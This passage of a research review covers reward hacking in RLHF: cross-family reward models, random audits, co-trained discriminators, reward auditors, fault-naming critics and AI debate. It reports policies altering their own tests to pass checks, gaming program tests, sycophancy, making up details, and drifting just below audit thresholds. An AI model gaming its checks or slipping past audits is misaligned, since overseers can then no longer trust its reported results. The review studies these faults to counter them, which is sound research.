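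| Llama | Llama | 0.17 | 0.66 |

Early in training, the Qwen reward model gave both policies an index about 0.3 higher than the Llama reward model did. Using a reward model from the other family therefore helped the Qwen policy but hurt the Llama policy. On average, the index was 0.002 higher within families than across them, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.10. The final averages were also close, at 0.54 within families and 0.52 across them.

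The policy's own family mattered more by the end. Wang and colleagues attribute the Llama policy's higher index to its weaker starting point, which left it fewer real improvements to make.

### The effects of more data and larger reward models

The amount of preference data affected the capture index much more than whether the reward model and policy came from the same family. When reward models picked the best of 64 answers, the average capture index was 0.42 for those trained on 5,000 preference pairs, 0.25 for those trained on 20,000, and 0.17 for those trained on 80,000. The difference between same-family and cross-family combinations was never more than 0.027.

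Wang and colleagues describe this as an effect of the reward model's capacity, but they varied only the amount of data. An earlier study did vary model size. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 comparisons labelled by a larger gold reward model. When the reward model picked the best of n answers, the change in gold reward followed the formula

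$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gold reward first rises and then falls, with a peak of α²/4β at d = α/2β. If β is halved and α stays the same, the peak is twice as high and twice as far from the starting policy.

Larger reward models led to higher gold rewards. In separate tests at a fixed size, more training data also raised gold rewards, although reward models of every size performed close to chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that reward models that predict new preferences equally well are equally hard to exploit, regardless of size and amount of training data. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that accuracy is not the only factor, because their Qwen and Llama reward models were equally accurate but had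 clearly different capture indexes early in training.

In Gao and colleagues' tests, a policy with 6 billion parameters didn't exploit the reward model more than one with 1.2 billion. The gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same for both. All their models came from the GPT-3 family, so the study doesn't show whether a shared family affects exploitation.

More data may bring diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the attainable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

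$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that training allows. Where data is the limit, going from 5,000 to 80,000 comparisons would raise the attainable gain by only about 15%. This doesn't contradict the large fall in the capture index, which measures how much of the proxy gain is real, not how large the real gain can become.

### Faults that grew and faults that only persisted

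Wang and colleagues also tested how training changed two faults. They asked the policy about 300 things that don't exist, such as invented laws and novels, and counted how often it made up details. They also asked it 300 ordinary factual questions, with and without a hint from the user that a wrong answer was right.

| Policy | Reward model | Made up details about nonexistent things | Gave no answer to factual questions | Answered factual questions correctly |
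|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Before reinforcement learning | 83% | 10% | 41% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 97% | 10% | 35% |
| Qwen | Llama | 17% | 67% | 21% |
| Llama | Before reinforcement learning | 95% | 21% | 35% |
| Llama | Qwen | 100% | 10% | 30% |
| Llama | Llama | 30% | 98% | 2% |

Neither reward model could check facts. The Qwen reward model scored invented details 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations higher than honest uncertainty, and both policies trained against it made up details in nearly every case. But they had already done so in 83% and 95% of cases before reinforcement learning, so the rate had little room to rise.

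The Llama reward model gives clearer evidence that policies learn whatever the reward model favors. It favored answers that looked diligent, such as explanations of how to look something up. Policies trained against it made up far fewer details, but they stopped answering most ordinary questions. In both cases, the fault depended on the reward model and not on whether it came from the policy's family.

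Reinforcement learning hardly changed sycophancy. Before training, a user's hint raised the share of wrong answers by 57 percentage points for Qwen and 64 for Llama, counting only responses that chose either the right answer or the suggested one. After training, the increases were within 9 points of these in every combination. The proxy rewards were about the same whether or not the policy followed the hint, but the gold reward was 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower when it did.

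The formula for the RLHF optimum predicts this for a fault that doesn't affect the reward. Wang and colleagues expect sycophancy to grow under a reward model that favors agreement. The large chat models that usually chose the sycophantic answer in Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests could be critics of this kind.

Formatting is one example of a rewarded habit that can develop during training. Headings, lists and similar features accounted for 35% of the increase in rent when the Qwen policy trained against the Qwen reward model, but at most 4% with the Llama reward model. Wang and colleagues also examined three series of larger public models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In all three, formatting became more common during preference training, then stayed level when developers trained the models on tasks with checkable answers.

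### Random audits and a second opinion

Since the proxy reward models couldn't detect some faults, Wang and colleagues tried using the gold reward to audit a small share of answers during training. An unaudited answer received its usual proxy reward. An audited one received

$$R = z_g - F \cdot \max(0,\ \rho - \tau)$$

where $z_g$ is the gold reward, ρ is the rent, τ is a tolerance and F sets the size of the fine. The researchers varied how often audits occurred while keeping the expected fine the same. For example, suppose that an answer's rent is 0.2 above the tolerance. If F is 50, the fine is 10, and with a 2% chance of an audit, the average fine is 0.2. If F is 5, the fine is 1, but with a 20% chance of an audit, the average is again 0.2.

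All these runs used the Qwen policy and Qwen reward model. The win rate is the share of questions on which the Gemma judges preferred the trained policy's answer to the starting policy's. It is a better guide here than the capture index because audits train the policy partly on the gold reward.

| Training method | Answers audited | Win rate | Capture index | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
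| No audits | 0% | 66.6% | 0.41 | 424 |
| Random audits, F = 50 | 2% | 67.2% | 0.20 | 479 |
| Random audits, F = 20 | 5% | 70.9% | 0.21 | 416 |
| Random audits, F = 5 | 20% | 71.4% | 0.11 | 504 |
| Targeted audits, F = 20 | 8.2% | 73.1% | 0.05 | 470 |
| Gold reward for every answer | 100% | 75.7% | −0.26 | 525 |
| Lower of the Qwen and Llama scores | 0% | 61.4% | 0.22 | 728 |
| Length penalty | 0% | 60.4% | 0.60 | 152 |

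Frequent audits with small penalties worked better than rare audits with large ones. Each tenfold increase in frequency raised the win rate by about 3.9 percentage points. Wang and colleagues think this is partly because a rare but very large penalty lets a few answers dominate a training step. More frequent audits also give the policy more gold rewards to learn from, but this seems to explain less of the improvement. Auditing 5% of answers without a penalty gave a win rate of 68.0%, compared with 70.9% with the penalty.

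Targeted audits checked an answer whenever the Qwen reward model scored it much higher than the Llama one did. They led to the highest win rate of the partial audits, but they checked more answers than the planned 5%, and the gain per audit was about the same as for random audits at 5%. A policy can also learn to avoid audits that follow a fixed rule. Slightly more answers than expected scored just below the audit threshold, though the difference from runs with random audits could be due to chance.

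The cross-family ensemble rewarded each answer with the lower of the Qwen and Llama scores, which should have helped if a second family reliably caught the first one's mistakes. It nearly halved the capture index, and the gold reward was slightly higher than without audits, but the Gemma judges rated the answers lower. One possible reason is that the ensemble took on the Llama reward model's preference for long answers. The Qwen policy's answers averaged 847 tokens when it trained against that model alone.

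The ensemble had only two runs, which differed noticeably, so the size of the loss is uncertain. Using the lower score may also have contributed to the loss. In Eisenstein and colleagues' tests, taking the minimum worked worse than other ways of combining scores, and averaging the scores of five reward models improved results. The experiment is therefore a warning about one simple ensemble, and it doesn't show that combining reward models from different families can't help.

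### When the critic's family matters

Family bias matters most when a judge compares models from different families. The 6.7-point advantage that Awuni and colleagues found is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighboring models in the top ten of the public ranking AlpacaEval 2.0. But in training, all the answers come from one policy, so a fixed bonus for its family has no effect.

Shared mistakes could matter in training too, but a critic from another family may not be much more independent. Models from different developers already make many of the same mistakes, and Wang and colleagues' reward models all learned from the same preference labels. A policy also doesn't need to share a reward model's weakness to exploit it. The Llama policy learned to invent details when trained with the Qwen reward model, and the Qwen policy learned to avoid questions when trained with the Llama one.

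The capture index could still miss some effects of a shared blind spot. It measures gains since the start of training, so it may barely change if a critic leaves in place a fault the policy already had. The sycophancy test measured one such fault directly, and it appeared with both families of reward model, but other faults could be specific to one family.

The gold reward may also have blind spots. It uses one reward model from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family, and all the proxy reward models were trained on their labels. If the gold and proxy rewards share an error, the capture index will count the resulting gain as real. The gold reward and the Gemma judges sometimes rank training methods differently, as their conflicting results for the ensemble show.

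The direct evidence also comes from small models. The reinforcement learning runs used only two families and one reward model from each, and the confidence interval does not rule out a same-family effect of up to 0.10 on the capture index. Larger models could behave differently. Roytburg and colleagues found more self-preference in some of them, and a reward model that can check facts would leave different faults for a policy to exploit. Repeating the four combinations with much larger models, and with several reward models from each family, would test whether the result holds.

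## Discriminators trained alongside language models

Unlike a fixed reward model, a discriminator that keeps training on the policy's latest answers can lower the scores of answers containing an artifact as that artifact becomes more common. Several research groups have recently added such discriminators to the training of language and music models, and their experiments are the strongest evidence that a critic can remove or prevent a systematic artifact.

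### Answers that are correct and look human

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, introduced a method called VARL for tasks where a program or another model can check the answer. Such a check leaves the style of the answer open. VARL therefore multiplies its result by the score of a discriminator, which learns to tell the policy's answers from demonstrations, most of them written by people:

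$$R(x,y) = \mathbb{1}[y \text{ passes the check}] \cdot D(\phi(y), x)$$

The first factor is 1 or 0. D is the estimated probability that the answer is a demonstration, and φ(y) is the part or summary of the answer that the discriminator receives. The policy and the discriminator start as copies of the same language model and train together.

The first task was to repair faulty Python programs, with 22,000 human repairs as demonstrations. VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65%. Training with the check alone produced about the same accuracy, but that model usually rewrote the program from scratch, despite instructions not to. VARL made small edits that closely matched human edits in size. Training with the discriminator alone also led to small edits but didn't improve accuracy.

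In the second task, writing stories, the check was whether a language model preferred the policy's story to a human one. A different, stronger model judged the final results, in which VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%. Training with the check alone raised it slightly more, but more than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories, and about 30% were overwritten, which was rare with every other method.

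The third task had a deliberately flawed check. The policy had to combine three or four numbers to reach a target and return two files, one with its solution and one with the test for it, so it could pass by changing the test. When trained with this check alone, it soon stopped solving the arithmetic problems and changed the test instead. VARL raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, nearly matching the accuracy from training on the unaltered test.

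A KL penalty prevented far less cheating than the discriminator. Damani and colleagues found cheating in more than 96% of answers at every penalty strength they tried, compared with 1% under VARL. They point out that the KL penalty works token by token, so it can stay small when a cheating answer reuses most of the starting model's usual text.

### How the score falls as a habit spreads

The ominous stories show why a discriminator penalizes a feature that occurs too often. Suppose that half of the policy's winning stories are ominous, compared with 10% of human ones. An ideal discriminator scores an ominous story at 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.50), or 0.17, and any other story at 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.50), or 0.64. An ominous story would have to win almost four times as often as the others to earn the same average reward. (Only winning stories count here because VARL's discriminator trains only on answers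 that pass the check.)

If ominous stories win only 1.5 times as often as other stories, the two kinds receive the same reward once about 19% of the winning stories are ominous. The discriminator limits how often the model writes ominous stories, but some excess remains as long as the check favors them.

More generally, Damani and colleagues show that with an ideal discriminator the average reward is

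$$\alpha\left(\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{4}\sum_z \frac{(\rho(z) - \pi(z))^2}{\rho(z) + \pi(z)}\right)$$

where α is the share of answers that pass the check, and ρ and π are the frequencies of each possible discriminator input z among demonstrations and policy answers. The sum is 0 if the frequencies match and 2 if they don't overlap at all. A policy that passes 50% of the time and matches the demonstrations exactly earns 0.25. One that passes 60% of the time, with a sum of 0.5, earns only 0.225. The policy can therefore lose reward by becoming more accurate if its answers become too unusual.

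Multiplying the two factors worked much better than adding them on the flawed check. When they are added, a cheating answer still earns 1 for passing the check, even if the discriminator is certain that the policy wrote it, but multiplying them gives it nothing. The choice made little difference in bug fixing, where passing the check didn't require an unusual style.

### The same discriminator, frozen and updated

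VARL differs from ordinary RLHF in several ways, so its results don't show how much of the benefit comes from updating the critic. Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026) tested this directly in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*. Their discriminator receives only eight numbers about an answer: its length, ratings of its helpfulness and harmlessness, and five for its mix of topics. It is a logistic regression on these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products, with 44 weights and a constant.

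The researchers trained a small chat model to imitate GPT-5.1's answers, then trained it further with reinforcement learning against the discriminator. In one run they froze the discriminator after its initial training, and in the other they kept refitting it to the chat model's recent answers.

| | Frozen discriminator | Updated discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (574 tokens at the start, 532 in the demonstrations) | 1,480 tokens | about 648 tokens |
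| Chance that a demonstration outscores a policy answer | 8% | 54% |
| Win rate against the original chat model | 58.1% | 85.8% |

The frozen discriminator had learned to give longer answers higher scores. The policy exploited this until the discriminator scored its answers as more demonstration-like than the demonstrations themselves. Refitting the discriminator largely prevented this with the same eight numbers and 44 weights, so the frozen discriminator didn't fail for lack of capacity.

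Updating the discriminator mattered less in other conditions. When the researchers left length out of its input, the win rate was 83.7% with a frozen discriminator and 84.6% with an updated one. The frozen discriminator also didn't cause such extreme growth when the policy hadn't first learned to imitate the demonstrations. Evidently a fixed critic can work well if it has no easily exploited preference, but developers would have to know which feature to remove.

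### Keeping two models in balance

Training two models against each other is often unstable. Damani and colleagues use four safeguards:

- Warm-up: for the first 20 steps, only the discriminator trains. Otherwise, the policy would presumably start by learning from nearly random scores.
- Filtering: the discriminator trains only on policy answers that pass the check. Without this, it could succeed by recognizing wrong answers, which the check already rejects.
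- Replay buffers: half of the policy answers in each discriminator batch are recent, and half are a random sample of all passing answers so far, which makes it harder for old habits to return.
- An accuracy threshold: the discriminator updates only when its accuracy on the latest answers is below 80%.

The threshold prevents the discriminator from becoming too strong. If the discriminator scores every policy answer near zero, a correct answer gets a reward hardly higher than a wrong one, and the policy has almost nothing to learn from. But while the discriminator is frozen, it acts as a fixed reward model. If it already recognizes most policy answers by one artifact, it won't learn to recognize a second until the policy has reduced the first. The paper's ablations don't test VARL's safeguards individually, so it is unclear which of them are necessary.

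Cheating under VARL rose briefly at around step 30 and then fell to almost nothing. Damani and colleagues suggest that once cheating became common, the discriminator learned to treat it as a sign that an output came from the policy. That would be a clear case of a critic removing an artifact after it had appeared. But the demonstrations for this task came from the language model o4-mini, and 10% of them cheated too. Once the policy cheated less often than that, an ideal discriminator would have favored cheating, which should have made it more common again. The replay buffers may help explain why this didn't happen.

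The actual discriminator must have behaved differently. It may have kept associating cheating with the policy because the buffer still held answers from the earlier peak. The policy may also have cheated in a recognizably different way from o4-mini. Or cheating may not have had time to return, since training lasted only one pass through 15,000 problems. The discriminator's scores for cheating answers by each model would help distinguish these explanations.

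### What the discriminator receives

In the story task, VARL's discriminator receives descriptions of the story instead of the story itself. Another language model describes the plot, characters, coherence, style and originality in at most three sentences each. The discriminator can't penalize anything that these descriptions omit.

The descriptions probably omit most verbal habits. In a sample story from VARL's starting model, the hero takes a deep breath five times. A description might call the style repetitive, but it would be unlikely to identify the repeated phrase or let the discriminator count it across thousands of stories.

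Damani and colleagues measured 15 features of the stories, including genre, tone, pacing and the amount of dialogue. VARL brought these closer to the human distribution, and some of them, such as tone and richness of description, are things the descriptions were supposed to mention. The results show that VARL can prevent broad habits such as overwriting or rewriting a whole program. The researchers didn't count words or phrases, so the results don't show that VARL would have stopped the goblins.

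Giving the discriminator the full text did not solve the problem. When the researchers tried this, the discriminator relied heavily on the length of the story. The policy's stories swung between longer and shorter, much like the number in the Dirac-GAN that keeps overshooting its target. They also won less often.

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a critic trained to prefer all expert text to all policy text learns to recognize style instead of good reasoning. They therefore add policy solutions whose final answers match the expert's to the critic's good examples, and expert solutions with deliberately inserted errors to its bad examples.

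Training with the best of three versions of the critic outperformed simple imitation in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset. On grade-school mathematics, one model reached 85.8% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for imitation. With a version of the critic that scored every token, accuracy was only 38.4%.

This design makes the critic less sensitive to the policy's habits. If the policy begins every solution, right or wrong, with the same phrase, the phrase appears in both the good and the bad examples and does little to help the critic tell them apart. A critic that looks for any difference from human text can detect such habits, but it may fixate on trivial ones such as length.

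### More varied chords in live music

In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) trained a model to add chords to a melody while a musician plays it. Reinforcement learning rewarded chords that fit the melody, and the model learned to repeat a few safe ones, which a listener notices quickly. One musician said of a model trained this way that "it just keeps giving me the same two chords".

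The researchers added a discriminator that receives only the chords and learns to distinguish the model's sequences from those in real songs. The table shows results on melodies not used in training. Harmony is the share of time the melody note belongs to the current chord. Variety is roughly the number of distinct kinds of chord sequence.

| | Harmony | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of real songs only | 0.368 | 29.5 |
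| Reinforcement learning without the discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 |
| Reinforcement learning with the discriminator | 0.497 | 26.6 |
| Real songs | 0.727 | 27.9 |

The discriminator restored most of the lost variety without reducing harmony. The gain in variety was consistent across three training runs of each version. Twelve experienced musicians felt more in control with the new model than with an earlier one, and found that the new model adapted faster. But the earlier model had trained on fewer songs and without a bonus for randomness, so these ratings don't isolate the effect of the discriminator.

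The discriminator needed only 67 updates to achieve this, during 1,000 policy updates. It trained once for every five policy updates during a 200-step warm-up. After that, it trained only when the policy was fooling it, which meant an average score of roughly 0.63 or higher.

The discriminator was less effective when it received the melody as well as the chords, and variety fell to 23.5. Wu and colleagues suspect that it memorized particular pairs of melody and chords from the training songs, as BigGAN's discriminator memorized photographs.

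The discriminator also failed to prevent a conspicuous fault, invalid chord sequences. The main training run included fixed penalties for these, as well as for long silences, stopping early and excessive repetition. When the researchers removed the penalties, the policy produced invalid sequences, even though the real songs contain none and an ideal discriminator would score such sequences zero.

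The form of the reward may explain this. Training adds the discriminator's term, −log(1 − D), to the reward for harmony. This term is 0 when D is 0 and never negative, so a low D removes a bonus but doesn't reduce the rest of an invalid sequence's reward. VARL had the same weakness on the flawed check when Damani and colleagues added its two factors instead of multiplying them. Restoring only the penalty for invalid sequences made the chords valid again, with harmony at 0.488 and variety at 25.1.

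### An auditor for the reward model

A critic can also learn to recognize attempts to exploit a reward model. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains two models using a fixed reward model. The Hacker looks for answers that score highly without being good, and the Auditor learns to detect them from the reward model's internal activations. The Hacker also receives a higher reward if it evades the Auditor. As in VARL, the Auditor trains partly on stored earlier answers, and its training pauses when it gets too far ahead of the Hacker.

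The researchers then freeze the Auditor and use it to train the real policy. They square or cube the Auditor's estimate that an answer is genuine, then multiply the answer's reward by the result. Squaring leaves 79% of the reward when the estimate is 0.89 and 4% when it is 0.21. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary RLHF | RLHF with a reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | RLHF with the Auditor |
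|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Average length of summaries, in tokens | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Programs that game their tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |

Among a set of high-scoring answers, the reward model gave genuine answers an average of 0.91 and exploits 0.89, while the Auditor gave them 0.89 and 0.21. The reward model's averages were close partly because the researchers had selected both groups for high scores. But the Auditor's success shows that the reward model's activations contained evidence of the exploits that its score didn't reflect, so fixing the problem might not have required a larger reward model.

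The Auditor worked even though it was frozen while the real policy trained. Beigi and colleagues attribute this to its earlier training against a Hacker that was trained to evade it. It was less effective against faults it hadn't been trained on. An Auditor trained only on sycophancy reduced test gaming from 61.3% to 48.2%, while one trained on test gaming reduced it to 19.6%.

### A critic that names a fault

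The critics above give each answer a single score. In *RLAC* (2025), the critic instead names one claim that is probably false, or one test that a program will probably fail, and an external validator checks whether the critic is right. If it is, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the policy gets 0; otherwise the rewards are reversed. An answer is fully correct only if its weakest claim is correct, so an ideal critic would need just one check per answer.

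The researchers used this method to train language models to write short biographies. In eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B, 88.9% of the facts were correct after this training, compared with 86.7% after training with a method that checks every fact and 65.3% before training. The new method needed about 77,000 checks, while the exhaustive one needed 439,000. The same automatic fact-checker was the validator and produced the final scores, so any errors it makes could inflate the scores of both methods.

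In a test with the smaller Qwen3-4B, the policy again exploited a frozen critic by learning to avoid the kinds of claim that the critic usually questioned. Precision was slightly higher with the frozen critic than with an updated one (82.5%, compared with 81.7%), but only because the policy wrote less. Its biographies contained 17.8 correct facts on average, down from 19.6 before training, whereas training with the updated critic raised the average to 21.6. By the end of training, about 81% of the claims the frozen critic questioned were true, compared with about 60% for the updated critic.

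The validator matters as much as the updates. Replacing its verdicts with random ones reduced precision to 60.7%, below the 61.9% before training. Reliance on a validator also limits which artifacts the method can remove. The method can correct a false date of birth, but a metaphor about goblins is neither true nor false, so the critic would get no reward for flagging it.

### When training makes a critic too cautious

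A critic that keeps learning improves only at what its own training rewards. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained critics to comment on a language model's solutions to mathematics problems. The model then revised its solutions. At first, the critic's only reward was whether the revised answer was correct, and it became too conservative, leaving correct answers alone but getting the model to fix too few wrong ones.

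Suppose criticism leads the solver to correct 30% of its wrong answers but to spoil half of its right ones. If the critic thinks an answer has a 40% chance of being right, approving it gives a correct final answer 40% of the time, while criticizing it gives one 38% of the time (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5). The critic therefore does better by approving an answer that it thinks is probably wrong.

A second reward measured the improvement from the first answer to the second. It subtracts the first answer's score, which the critic can't influence, so the incentive stays the same, and this critic also became conservative. A third reward gave 1 point for correcting a wrong answer and 0.2 for preserving a right one. That critic became too aggressive. With the figures above, it would gain by criticizing any answer with less than a 75% chance of being right.

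Xi and colleagues solved much of the problem by first rewarding the critic only for correctly judging whether the original answer was right, then also rewarding it for successful revisions. On a set of competition problems, the 3-billion-parameter solver got 36.9% right by itself, 48.6% with this critic, and 46.1% with the best critic trained only on the solver's results.

The difference in accuracy was larger. The new critic correctly judged 82.8% of the original answers, compared with 69.3% for the other critic. A critic can thus help the policy improve while misjudging nearly a third of its answers. This training also requires a reliable way to tell which original answers are right. Mathematics problems with known solutions provide one, but matters of style usually don't.

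## Debate between AI systems

The critics discussed so far mostly score outputs. In a debate, the critic instead tells a judge what is wrong with an answer, and the judge decides whether the criticism holds. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train models on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two models state their answers and then take turns making short statements. A person, or a model trained to predict that person's verdicts, picks the winner, and training rewards the debaters for winning.

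Suppose someone asks two models where to go on vacation. One suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge only has to check the latest point, without having to think of passports unprompted.

A critic in a debate only has to find a flaw and point to it, and a much weaker judge may be able to confirm it. A discriminator gives a score without reasons that a judge could check, so the score itself has to be right. The critic in *RLAC* also makes specific claims, but an external validator checks them, whereas the judge in a debate has only the arguments and its own knowledge.

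### How a short debate can expose a lie

Irving and colleagues base their hopes for debate on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Suppose a model states how many prime numbers there are below a billion, which is too many for the judge to count. The model must also state how many are in the lower half of that range, which fixes the number for the upper half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and the opponent picks that half for the model to split again. After about 30 splits, the dispute is about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. This check exposes a false total, but an honest model passes it whichever halves the opponent picks.

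In complexity theory terms, a judge who checks answers directly can handle problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to verify. Irving and colleagues proved that debate with perfect play extends this to PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. PSPACE contains NP and is probably much larger.

"AI safety via debate" tested debate on handwritten digits. The judge was a small network that could identify a digit from six random pixels 59.4% of the time. Two search algorithms with access to the whole image claimed different digits and took turns revealing pixels to the judge, three each. The honest side won 88.9% of the time, even though the dishonest side could use whichever false digit worked best.

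Most of the successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues think this is because the rules allowed debaters to reveal only the digit's white pixels. The honest debater could have proved that a 5 wasn't an 8 by showing a black pixel where an 8 would be white, but the rules didn't allow it.

Another advantage of debate over a fixed reward model is that the critic can improve along with the policy. If both are copies of one model, training that makes the policy better at producing subtle errors may also make the critic better at finding them. The debaters can also give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood.

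### When both debaters have the same artifact

A debate penalizes a flaw only if the opponent notices it, gains by pointing it out, and convinces the judge that it matters. This is less likely if the opponent has the same flaw, as copies of one model often will.

Let a be 1 if a debater's answer contains an artifact and 0 if it doesn't, and suppose that the two debaters are otherwise equally good. The probability that debater A beats debater B is

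$$P(\text{A wins}) = \sigma\big(b\,(a_A - a_B)\big)$$

where b measures how strongly the judge favors the artifact. With b at 0.4, A's chances are:

| | B uses the artifact | B doesn't use it |
|---|---|---|
| A uses the artifact | 50% | 60% |
| A doesn't use it | 40% | 50% |

A debater that uses the artifact wins 60% of the time against one that doesn't, so training leads both debaters to use it and restores it if either one drops it. When both use it, the advantage cancels out and each wins 50% of the time. Each would also win 50% of the time if neither used it, so developers can't tell the two cases apart from win rates.

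If b is 0, every entry in the table is 50%, so there is no incentive to keep or drop the artifact. Dropping it is an advantage only if b is negative, meaning the judge penalizes the artifact. A fixed reward model with the same preferences would push the policy in the same direction, so comparing two answers doesn't help by itself.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) found in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that a policy solving mathematics problems learned to exploit a judge model even faster when the judge chose between two of the policy's solutions than when it assessed one.

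### What changes when a debater names the artifact

Criticism can change b. If a debater tells the judge that the artifact adds nothing, and b falls from 0.4 to −0.4, a debater without the artifact wins 60% of the time. If the criticism only lowers b to 0.1, that debater still wins slightly less than half the time. If both debaters use the artifact, criticizing it has no effect, because b multiplies a difference of zero.

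A debater therefore has to drop the artifact and name it in the same debate, which may be hard to learn. Suppose that it drops the artifact in a share p of debates and independently names it in a share q, while its opponent always uses the artifact and never names it. If naming it changes b to −0.4, the debater's win rate is about

$$0.5 + 0.1\,p\,(2q - 1)$$

Dropping the artifact benefits the debater only if it already names the artifact more than half the time. If p and q both start at 1%, training pushes p down further. StyleGAN's generator may have kept producing blobs for a similar reason. A debater could avoid this by learning to name the artifact only when its own answer doesn't contain it.

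Giving the debaters different roles also helps. If one model answers and the other only criticizes, the critic has no answer of its own that could contain the artifact, so criticizing the artifact can lower only the answering model's score. The answering model does better without the artifact whenever that criticism would lower its score more than the artifact raises it.

Even a separate critic may fail to notice the artifact if it makes the same mistakes as the policy, and the judge may also find nothing wrong with the artifact. A critic could truthfully object that ChatGPT puts goblins in too many of its answers, but a judge with one answer to read can't check this. The debate would have to be about a large set of answers. "AI Safety via Debate" (Irving et al.) allows for questions that are too long for the judge to read, and the debaters reveal small parts of them. In a debate about 1,000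 answers, the critic could list those with goblins, and the judge could check a few of them and compare the count with human writing. The experiments below all use debates about single questions or tasks, so they don't test this.

### Rhetorical tricks and human judges

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) measured how far style can sway human judges. In debates about detective stories, one model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments to use one of four tricks: needless jargon, extra length, logical fallacies, or a strong first impression. Each of 369 participants judged one debate.

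The tricks shifted verdicts toward the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). If both sides would otherwise be equally likely to win, this corresponds to a b of about 0.35, and a debater that gave up the tricks while its opponent kept using them would win 41% of the time. The study can't show which of the four tricks works best, because their estimates ranged only from 7.1 to 11.1 points and none was significant on its own.

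Judges who correctly identified the side with the trick chose it 48% of the time, while other judges chose it 63% of the time. Identifying that side therefore seems to cancel its advantage without penalizing it much. However, judges answered the question about bias only after giving their verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it.

Only 30% of judges identified the right side, but Liu and colleagues kept the other side's arguments unchanged, so no debater could point out a trick. The result therefore measures b before anyone names the artifact. This estimate of b may also be too high for ordinary debates, because the researchers kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six language models.

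Judges' accuracy also depended on speaking order. They were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

Without an opponent, true claims may not be much more convincing than false ones. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that when people had little confidence in their own view, AI models were equally persuasive arguing for true and false claims. False claims were less persuasive only to people who were already confident of the truth.

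### Experiments with untrained debaters

Much of the early research used long stories that the judge could not read. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the stories were 5,000 to 8,000 words long, and the debaters could show the judge verified quotations. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model or person argues for an answer that is wrong half the time.

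In earlier experiments, debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi et al., 2023), judges could question the debaters between turns, and debate helped when the debaters were skilled people. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) also found gains with language models as debaters. In these experiments, though, part of the benefit may have come from the debaters' quotations, which gave judges evidence they would otherwise have lacked.

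*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, programming, logic and pictures. Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task when the consultant was randomly assigned a side. But this baseline is easy to beat, because nobody contradicts a consultant who is arguing for a wrong answer.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used a fairer baseline. A strong model solved programming and logic problems and defended its answers, and a weaker model judged whether they were right. In the debate version, the strong model also acted as a critic that could agree or disagree with the answer. The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's macro-F1, an accuracy score that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers.

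| Debater | Judge | Change in macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points |

In the three successful pairings, the judge approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers. A model can therefore find many errors in its own answers, so it doesn't have all the same blind spots when criticizing as when answering.

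In the two pairings without a clear gain, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge also checked the answers less often when a critic was present, and summarized the criticism instead of verifying it. With only five pairings, it is hard to separate these causes from general ability. Elasky and colleagues, who add a mathematics test in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, say that the judge has to be above a certain level of capability for debate to help.

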